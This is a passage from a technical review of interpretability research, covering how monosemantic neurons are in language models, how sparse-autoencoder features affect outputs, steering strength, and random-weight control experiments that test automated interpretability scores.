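Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the classic examples of tangled neurons in the image classifier Inception v1. He now thinks he and others misread them. The early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If he is right, part of the change in the verdict comes from changes in the networks rather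 than in the describers.

What a neuron detects can also seem arbitrary to someone who sees only the finished network. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth *recursive generalization* and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining polysemanticity.

His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of the activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

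$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the neuron's input, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be negative, which makes $a$ negative as well. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$ to the *residual stream*, the running total that all layers read from and add to, so a strongly negative activation pushes the stream in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{w}$.

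That makes it reasonable to count the poles separately, but counting them separately also makes a high percentage easier to reach. A rater in 2023 would have called a neuron polysemantic if it responded to Korean text at one pole and HTTP requests at the other, whereas this method counts it as two poles that each respond to one thing.

Cammarata's most useful example for evaluation is a neuron about the Titanic. His tool identified other, seemingly unrelated functions for it. When he looked more closely, he found that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the words before the token. Anyone who relied on its score would have concluded that a fairly clear neuron had several unrelated functions.

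### What Goodfire and Anthropic measured

More systematic evidence came in November 2026 from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a Goodfire study that Cammarata co-authored. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

To check how many activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, so they concentrated on describing those extremes.

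To find out how many functions a neuron has, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into *modes* and described each mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. The grouping depends on how the model uses the activation, so two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode. It can also separate exceptions from a neuron's main function. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a one-line description would have to omit or become broader to include.

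Agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. The predictions undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
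- A language model wrote texts from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the easiest to achieve, because almost any random passage has nothing to do with Colorado, so a description such as "American states" might do nearly as well as the correct one. The second is harder, because the predictions have to work inside the model. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible prediction would remove 0.08 of that, a score of 73% means that the description removed about 0.058. The third shows that the described concept activates the neuron, even in texts that nobody had collected, but it can't rule out that other things activate it too.

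In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs alone show no connection, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" at its negative pole. An automated description by Choi and colleagues, whose 2024 descriptions were typical of those in wide use, doesn't mention the name.

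Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% is the share of cases in which a neuron added unrelated concepts at once, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that added one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would never be counted. The finding suggests that a neuron seldom pushes the output towards something irrelevant, which matters for interference. But a monitor that watches the John neuron for signs of hacking would still raise a false alarm on the Gospel.

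### Which texts, and how many neurons

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but asks which texts it rests on. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected, and that is likeliest on unusual input. The post proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to confuse models, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

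The worry applies to the 2.9% increase in loss, which is an average. The loss could rise slightly on all ordinary text, or double on 2.9% of it and stay the same on the rest. If the weak activations matter mainly in rare situations, a test on common text would miss most of their value. Writing new texts to activate a neuron addresses part of the objection, since these texts aren't limited to a fixed collection, but an agent that starts from a description will write about what the description mentions.

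The result also depends on which model is tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per description, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions for a single token.

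Goodfire's own figure also looks less extreme when all active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert's neurons counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and allows the same rise in loss.

The router may partly explain why the neurons still look selective. If an expert receives only tokens from legal texts, nobody will see its neurons respond to recipes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This makes it risky to apply the result to models without a router, but it isn't a problem for understanding these models as they run, since the recipes never reach those neurons. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this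 check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

A reader rarely needs all 286,000 neurons, because far fewer can be relevant to a single question than the model needs to keep its loss low. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace which neurons cause a particular output.

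### What counts as one job

The 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. The imaginary neuron from earlier had 1,000 activations, and the strongest 50 were on academic citations. A rater who looked only at the top 3% would see 30 citations and conclude that the neuron has one main job. Ablation could justify such a cutoff, since a rater can reasonably ignore activations that change nothing. But the ablation result has to come from the neuron in question, not from an average over all neurons.

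Cammarata acknowledges that the share varies with the threshold, the depth in the model and what one views as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept. He says weak activations usually add related subjects, such as other voyages and steam engines for the Titanic neuron. In small samples of strong activations that he studied more closely, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures. He included a single number because early readers felt lost without one, but he warns against relying on it too heavily.

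The John neuron raises the same difficulty. "Words that lead to the name John" is one concept to someone predicting the next token, but an accident of naming to someone who wants to find everything the model knows about password cracking. Any two texts have something in common, so a describer that can look at inputs, outputs and circuits will find a shared trait more often than one that sees only inputs. Some of those traits will be real discoveries, like "boat" for the Titanic neuron, and others will be coincidences. A researcher can tell them apart only by testing whether the trait predicts new activations.

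### Whether descriptions amount to understanding

Even a correct list of a neuron's jobs may explain little. Newsroomamerica.com (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. The V shape is a better description than "cats and cars", but it doesn't explain how the network tells a cat from a car. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

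Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His estimate and Hilton's are compatible, because nine in ten of a model's neurons could have sensible descriptions even if nobody could explain how those neurons together write a proof or tell a lie.

testingthewaters suggests a simple minimum, which is that an explanation should tell a reader more than the prompt does. There is some evidence on this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions carry useful information, though not enough to make other tools unnecessary.

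### Comparing neurons with features

It is tempting to line up the old and new results and conclude that neurons have caught up with features, or that features were never needed. But the studies differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| Study | Who or what described the neurons | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4, from strong excerpts | Simulation score of 0.8 or more | About 1 in 300 |
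| Bricken and colleagues | A person who saw texts and effects on the next token | 14-point rubric | Median 0 |
| Cammarata | Preliminary audits, poles taken separately | One main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Agents running experiments | Active or not, against random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | Readings of what a neuron adds to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |

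The annotator in Bricken and colleagues' study was an expert who could see effects on the output, and he still couldn't form a hypothesis about the median neuron. The table therefore doesn't support attributing the poor verdict on neurons simply to weak language models. The model he studied had a single layer with 512 neurons, and these may have mixed unrelated functions while those of a large modern model do not. Or he might have worked out what they did if he had been able to run experiments, as Goodfire's agents did. We can't tell which explanation is right without testing the new describers on the old neurons.

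A weak describer can also bias a comparison between two kinds of unit. Suppose 90% of neurons and 90% of features have a clear job, but the texts for a neuron look more varied. If a describer finds the job for 20% of the clear neurons and 80% of the clear features, the scores are 18% and 72%. A better describer that succeeds 95% of the time on both would score about 86% for each. The first scores would correctly show that the weak describer does worse on neurons, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that fewer neurons than features have a clear job.

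Tigges and colleagues' 95% accuracy for neurons is far above the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues reported for features, but the two results are not directly comparable. The 0.74 came from single-attempt descriptions tested on activations of every strength, whereas the agents could experiment first and focused on strong activations. To compare neurons with features, a researcher would have to give the same agents both kinds of unit from the same layer of one model, with the same texts, range of activations and limit on the number of modes. The researcher should also put random directions through the procedure to check whether the agents can find a plausible function for anything.

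Clean neurons wouldn't make every dictionary redundant either. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition among neurons would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. On this view, a dictionary for neuron activations, like the one from 2023, may have almost no superposition to separate, while a dictionary for the residual stream still does. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai was preparing a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

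## Tests of what a feature does to the output

A description can be accurate about when a feature is active but leave out what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. The feature seems to help the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from only the sentences that activate it or only the effect of amplifying it.

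A feature's effect on the output can differ from what its activating inputs suggest because the autoencoder learns its encoder weights separately from its decoder directions. The autoencoder's training also does not account for how the rest of the model turns a feature's direction into a prediction.

### Logit weights in a one-layer model

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the last step is short enough to write down. The logit weights of feature $i$, one for each token in the vocabulary, are

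$$\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has 512 numbers, one per neuron. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ contains what each neuron writes to the residual stream, which has 128 numbers in this model. Before predicting, the model normalizes the stream by subtracting its mean and rescaling. The matrix $\pi$ does the subtraction, and $L$ approximates the rescaling with fixed factors. $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into a score for each token.

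Suppose a model has two neurons, three numbers in its residual stream and three tokens, and that a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8).

1. The neurons write (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 2.5), so the feature writes 0.6 × (5, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5, 2.5) = (3, 4, 2).
2. Subtracting the mean, 3, leaves (0, 1, −1).
3. Rescaling by a factor of 2 gives (0, 2, −2).
4. The unembedding lists are (0, 2, −1.5) for an Arabic token, (3, 0.5, 0) for "the" and (1, 1, 1) for a full stop. Multiplying and adding gives scores of 7, 1 and 0.

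Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit weights to make their median zero. In this example, the shifted weights are 6, 0 and −1. If the feature's activation is 0.5, it adds 3, 0 and −0.5 to the scores. If the three tokens were equally likely before, the Arabic token's probability rises from 33% to 93%.

Logit weights can overstate what a feature does. Its activations may be too small for the weights to matter, or it may be active only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely. If other features had already lowered the Arabic token's score by 20, adding 3 would leave its probability close to zero. The fixed factors in $L$ are also approximate, because the real rescaling depends on everything else in the stream. Bricken and colleagues used ablation to rule out these problems for the Arabic feature.

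### Predicting effects from a description

Bricken and colleagues then used logit weights to test the descriptions that Claude had written for features and neurons. They gave Claude a description and 100 tokens, 50 of them random and 50 from among those the feature promotes most. Claude had to say which tokens could plausibly follow when the feature was active. On average, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

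The difference is clear, but 74% is not a very high score. A scorer could reach it by rejecting every random token and recognizing only 48% of the promoted ones.

Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens as well as the activating texts when it wrote the descriptions, and the test used roughly the next fifty tokens. If the top ten are all Arabic, a description that mentions Arabic will probably fit the next fifty too. Claude saw the same kind of information for neurons, so the comparison between features and neurons is fair, but the 74% probably overstates how well activating texts alone predict effects. Seeing the top ten helps only if the promoted tokens have a common theme. In the copy of the model with shuffled weights they had none, and the median score was 50%.

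Finding the promoted tokens requires only the weights of the model and the autoencoder, so researchers can do it for every feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding activating texts for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, even with a small sample of 25,000 short texts. Reading the neurons' promoted tokens from the weights takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 140 times fewer. At the same number of operations per feature, a dictionary of 34 million features would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or under seven minutes at 10¹⁴ operations a second. Turning the token lists into sentences still requires a describer, which uses far more computation than finding the tokens.

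### What later layers do to the effect

In a deep model, the same calculation leaves out most of the ways a feature can affect the output. The residual stream carries the feature's direction to the end of the model, so researchers can still multiply it by the unembedding matrix. But every layer in between also takes the direction as input and adds something to the stream in response, and these additions may change the output more than the direct effect does.

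In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured where the direct calculation works. For each of 100 random features per layer in two Gemma 2 models, they listed the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* is high if setting the feature to a high value makes a token on the list likely.

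In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, so the list poorly described both what activates them and what they promote. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

For example, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", and its list consists of forms of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues forced it to a very high value, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affects the output, but only because later layers predict what usually follows "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and moderately increasing its value made the model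 write about a girl with messy hair.

Deleting features gives similar results. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single word, whose expected effect is obvious. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, deleting these features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers. Deletions in early layers acted by disrupting the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

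Many of these effects were small, however. Deleting the feature changed the word's score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of ordinary-noun features. The results also depended on who had trained the dictionary. With one family of dictionaries, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96 to 98% of the time. An ablation test therefore measures the dictionary as well as the model, and a feature's effect may be small because neighbouring features do the same job.

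### When the effect changes with the context

A list of promoted tokens also assumes that a feature pushes the output in the same direction every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how the scores of all tokens changed. They measured consistency as the average similarity between pairs of contexts:

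$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the list of score changes in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. $C$ is 1 if removal always shifts the scores in the same direction, and about 0 if the shifts are unrelated.

In three dictionaries of about 65,000 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, few of the tested features had an effect with one consistent direction. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in often had effects with some structure, but these usually spanned several directions. Features for following patterns in the prompt had far less consistent effects.

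If the prompt repeats a sequence of random words, the model should copy whatever word came next the first time. A feature that helps it do this promotes a different word in each prompt, so its average effect on the vocabulary would look like noise.

Features whose promoted tokens don't seem to make sense can still matter a great deal. In one task, the prompt links sets of random words to labels, and the model has to give the right label for a new example. Removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 94% on average. Anyone who judged the first nine by whether their promoted tokens make sense would probably have discarded them.

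### Descriptions written from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing descriptions from a feature's effects. One gives the describer the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses according to its weights. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and gives the describer the tokens whose scores change most, which includes the work of later layers. They compared both with the usual descriptions from activating texts, using two tests:

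- **Input test:** a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation.
- **Output test:** the model continues three short prompts at four settings of the feature, which produces 12 texts. It does the same for two random features. A judge reads the description and picks the set of texts that it matches, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

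For dictionaries of Gemma 2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test for about 57% of features and the output test for 49%. Descriptions based on the weights did better on the output test, passing for 57% of features, as did those based on amplification, which passed for 55%. Descriptions based on both the weights and amplification, without any activating texts, still passed the input test for 53% of features.

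The output results look more modest once we subtract lucky guesses. If the judge recognizes a share $s$ of the features and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is $s + (1-s)/3$. A pass rate of 49% then implies that the judge recognized 24% of the features, and 57% implies 35%. Writing descriptions from the weights therefore increases the recognized share by almost half, but most features remain unrecognized. Some of the failures may be due to errors by the judge, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy.

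Combining activating texts with promoted tokens worked best and raised the pass rate on the input test to about 67%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that some of that gain may come from longer descriptions, which give the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature.

### How often the two descriptions disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read two descriptions of each of 100 random features of Gemma 2 2B, one based on the texts that activate the feature and one based on the weights, to see how the two kinds differ.

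| Relation between the descriptions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both concern dramatic or suspenseful stories |
| Different aspects that combine into one meaning | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
| Effects describe a broader concept | 23% | The effects concern birdwatching in general |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places and organizations; self-reflection and purpose |

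The descriptions differed in 59% of cases, but they were unrelated in only 13%. With 100 features, the margin of error is about 10 points for the first figure and 7 for the second. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common in a whole dictionary, where many descriptions are poor.

A description from the weights can also help with features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating text and used their promoted and suppressed tokens to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the neuron-layer features. This shows that many of the features can activate, but not that they matter in practice. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after a start-of-text marker, which is unlike ordinary text.

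### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026) go further in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classifying features without texts or a describer. They multiply the encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find which tokens should activate a feature, and the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the feature should promote. A feature counts as *token-coherent* if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores concentrate on a few tokens.

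By the decoder calculation, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are token-coherent. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it starts near zero and reaches more than 50% in the last layer. The encoder calculation finds many coherent features in Llama's first layers and almost none after the first third. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, and Llama doesn't.

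These percentages depend on the cutoffs, and stricter cutoffs would lower the 24%. Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The pattern across layers is more reliable, because it hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs.

They also checked the predictions by ablating each feature on the text that activates it most. Removing a token-coherent feature typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparison features that were active at the same position and had directions of the same length, the typical change was only 0.02 to 0.13. The effects would presumably be smaller on text that activates the features less.

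Some of the features without readable tokens instead affect attention, the part of each layer where tokens take in information from earlier tokens. A feature can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how much attention that token receives from later ones. Liu and Deng calculated both effects on the next layer from the weights. Removing the features they had identified as directing a token's attention to something specific changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature, by the median in each test. A middle-layer feature with a meaningless token list may therefore be directing attention, and a test that checks only promoted tokens would miss this.

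### Steering a feature and recognizing the change

Logit weights can't capture this indirect work, but running the model with the feature changed can. Paulo and colleagues do this with *intervention scoring*, which asks whether a description fits the text that a model writes when someone steers the feature:

1. Take 40 texts that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first token where it is active.
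2. On ten of them, increase the feature and show the describer which next tokens become more likely. The describer writes a short description, such as "numbers".
3. On the other 30, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once with the feature increased and once without.
4. Measure how much more likely the description seems to a scorer after it reads the steered text than after it reads the ordinary one.

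The score is the average of

$$\log P(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log P(z \mid \text{ordinary text})$$

where $z$ is the description. If its probability is 0.004 after the ordinary text and 0.02 after the steered text, the difference is ln 5, or about 1.6. A description that fits both texts equally well scores 0, even if it is a perfect summary of what activates the feature.

Features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a random one, and higher than the same features with shuffled descriptions. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. So some features, such as the one for words about reputation, look muddled from their activating texts but have effects that are easy to describe. Scores were low in early layers, perhaps partly because eight tokens are too few to show much of what an early feature does.

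Intervention scoring gives each feature a number rather than a pass or a fail, so it doesn't yield a share of features explained. The other methods do, but each has its own idea of what counts:

| Method | What counts as success | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Description from activating texts (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Judge picks the steered texts out of three sets | 49%, or 24% without lucky guesses |
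| Description from the weights (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Same | 57%, or 35% |
| Description from amplification (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Same | 55%, or 32% |
| Output score (Arad and colleagues) | Score of at least 0.01 when forced | About 40% |
| Decoder calculation (Liu and Deng) | Top tokens are coherent | 24–26% in Gemma 2 |

All these figures are for Gemma 2 models. They suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of the features in these dictionaries affect particular tokens in ways that current methods can read. The rest may act through later layers, have effects that vary with the context, or have almost no effect.

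### Causes or effects?

Researchers disagree about whether to define a feature by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output. Liu and Deng object that descriptions based on activating texts are only correlational, since they don't show how suppressing the feature would change the model. Paulo and colleagues add that a feature's effects are sometimes much easier to describe than its activating inputs. For example, a "reputation" feature is active when the model is about to mention reputation, and predicting when that will happen could require redoing much of the model's own computation.

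Defining a feature by its effects can obscure when it is active. A copying feature promotes a random collection of tokens, even though "text that repeats an earlier sequence" could be a short and accurate description of when it is active. The effects also depend on the rest of the model. If someone retrained only the later layers, the feature would be active on the same texts but might affect the output differently.

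Understanding a feature in the middle of a computation requires knowing both what activates it and what it affects. In practice, which matters more depends on the use. Detecting bugs in code requires knowing when a feature is active, while steering the model requires knowing the feature's effects, and the texts that activate it are a poor guide to those. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in each steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This is a little circular, since the output score uses the same lists. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking features by activation statistics alone makes steering worse than it could be.

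### When steering goes too far

Steering can also produce effects that the feature never has in normal use. Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value while the model processed a list of numbers. The feature reaches that value in real text, but probably never together with the other features that such a list activates. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum goes beyond any observed value.

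Very strong steering also makes features look easier to interpret than they are. At a high enough setting, the "hair" feature made the model write nothing but "hair", and any description that mentions hair would pass a test on that text. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength of intervention, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ordinary and the steered predictions:

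$$D = \sum_t p_{\text{ordinary}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ordinary}}(t)}{p_{\text{steered}}(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. If steering raises one token from 10% to 50% and lowers all others in proportion, $D$ is about 0.37. Gur-Arieh and colleagues aimed for values of $D$ of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 0.5 and 1 instead, the test results were similar but the text became more degenerate, so they kept the lower values.

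A fixed divergence limits how far the predictions move, but not how far the model's internal state moves. Suppose one feature reaches a divergence of 0.5 at an activation of 5, a common value for that feature, while another needs an activation of 80 but never exceeds 8 in real text. The second feature's score measures its effect at ten times its natural maximum. The features with the least influence need the largest activations, so their scores are the least trustworthy. Reporting the required activation next to each score would reveal such cases.

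Ablation avoids extreme values, because it only removes activity that was already there. But it can still create an unnatural state, for example by removing one of three features that always occur together. The comparisons with similar features in the studies by Hoang and colleagues and by Liu and Deng help control for this, because removing a comparison feature disturbs the model too.

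## Control experiments on the automated scores

A score for how understandable features are should be low when there is nothing to understand. Researchers can test this with controls, such as an untrained model, a dictionary of random directions, or a description taken from a different feature. If the score stays high on a control, a high score on real features can't be evidence of whatever that control lacks.

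### Models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues used the shuffled-weights copy of their one-layer model as a control of this kind. Shuffling keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement. The human annotator had scored the copy's features below the real ones, but in the automated test, where Claude predicted activations from descriptions, the shuffled model's median feature scored higher than the real model's.

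Many of the shuffled model's features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", which a language model can easily describe and predict. The rest were active on arbitrary-looking pieces of LaTeX, code and similar text, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of them. The real dictionary had fewer single-token features. Among the other features, those from the real dictionary scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as badly as neurons.

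An average score can hide the advantage of real features over those from a shuffled model. Suppose 20% of the real features are single-token features that score 0.9, and the other 80% score 0.5. In the shuffled model, 60% are single-token features that score 0.9, and the other 40% score 0.2. Single-token features score the same in both models, and the other features score higher in the real one, but the real average is 0.58 and the shuffled average is 0.62.

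Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried random weights on much larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared dictionaries trained on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", before any training
- a model whose weights are all random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
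- the same, but with the trained model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output) left in place
- the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

In the last version, the model receives nothing that identifies the token, so scores should be at chance. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and score the descriptions by fuzzing. The three versions with random weights scored similarly to the trained model, and all four scored far from the noise version. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Samples of this size could miss small differences between versions. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 has a margin of error of 0.04.

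The scores also barely changed with the quality of the dictionary. For the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary with only twice as many features as the layer has dimensions and four features active per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the usual dictionary, which has 64 times as many features as dimensions, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

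### Why a random model has describable features

In a random model, each token still has its own embedding, which the random weights turn into much the same activations every time. The autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "Fest" even though the model has learned nothing about festivals.

Heap and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. Suppose a layer's input is a sparse combination of concepts, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ says how strongly each concept is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

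$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so the output is as sparse a combination as the input was. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear functions that real layers also apply. In experiments with toy data and word embeddings, small random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random models mostly preserve sparse structure or partly create it.

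They also measured how many different tokens a feature responds to. They took the examples that activate a feature most strongly and worked out the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower, and features didn't become more complex with depth. In the printed examples, all nine sampled features from random versions of the largest model responded to a single token each, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Christian", while a feature from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic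 agencies.

The noise version had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone proves nothing. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. For these features, the scorer could use a description to recognize a varied set of tokens.

### Is a high score on a random model a mistake?

Fuzzing and detection test whether a description fits a feature's activations. If a feature is active on "Fest" and the description is "the token Fest", a high score is correct, whether or not the model was trained. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the dictionary has found something the model learned.

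Heap and colleagues make a similarly limited claim in the later version of their paper. They say that average scores don't show that sparse autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing more. Tests of features' effects on the output do better on this control, because the features of a shuffled model don't affect its output in a sensible way. Claude's guesses about which tokens those features promote were no better than chance.

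The problem is worse for dictionaries in which more features respond to only one token. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* looked for such features among 3.5 million from five models. They were concentrated in the first layer, and in residual-stream dictionaries they became much rarer with scale. Average scores from early layers of small models are therefore the easiest to reproduce without any learned structure. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet come from the middle of a large model and are probably less affected, but nobody has published a random-weight control for them.

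### Random feature directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. They trained three restricted kinds of autoencoder, mainly on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is random and never changes, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
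- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the threshold for activation and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

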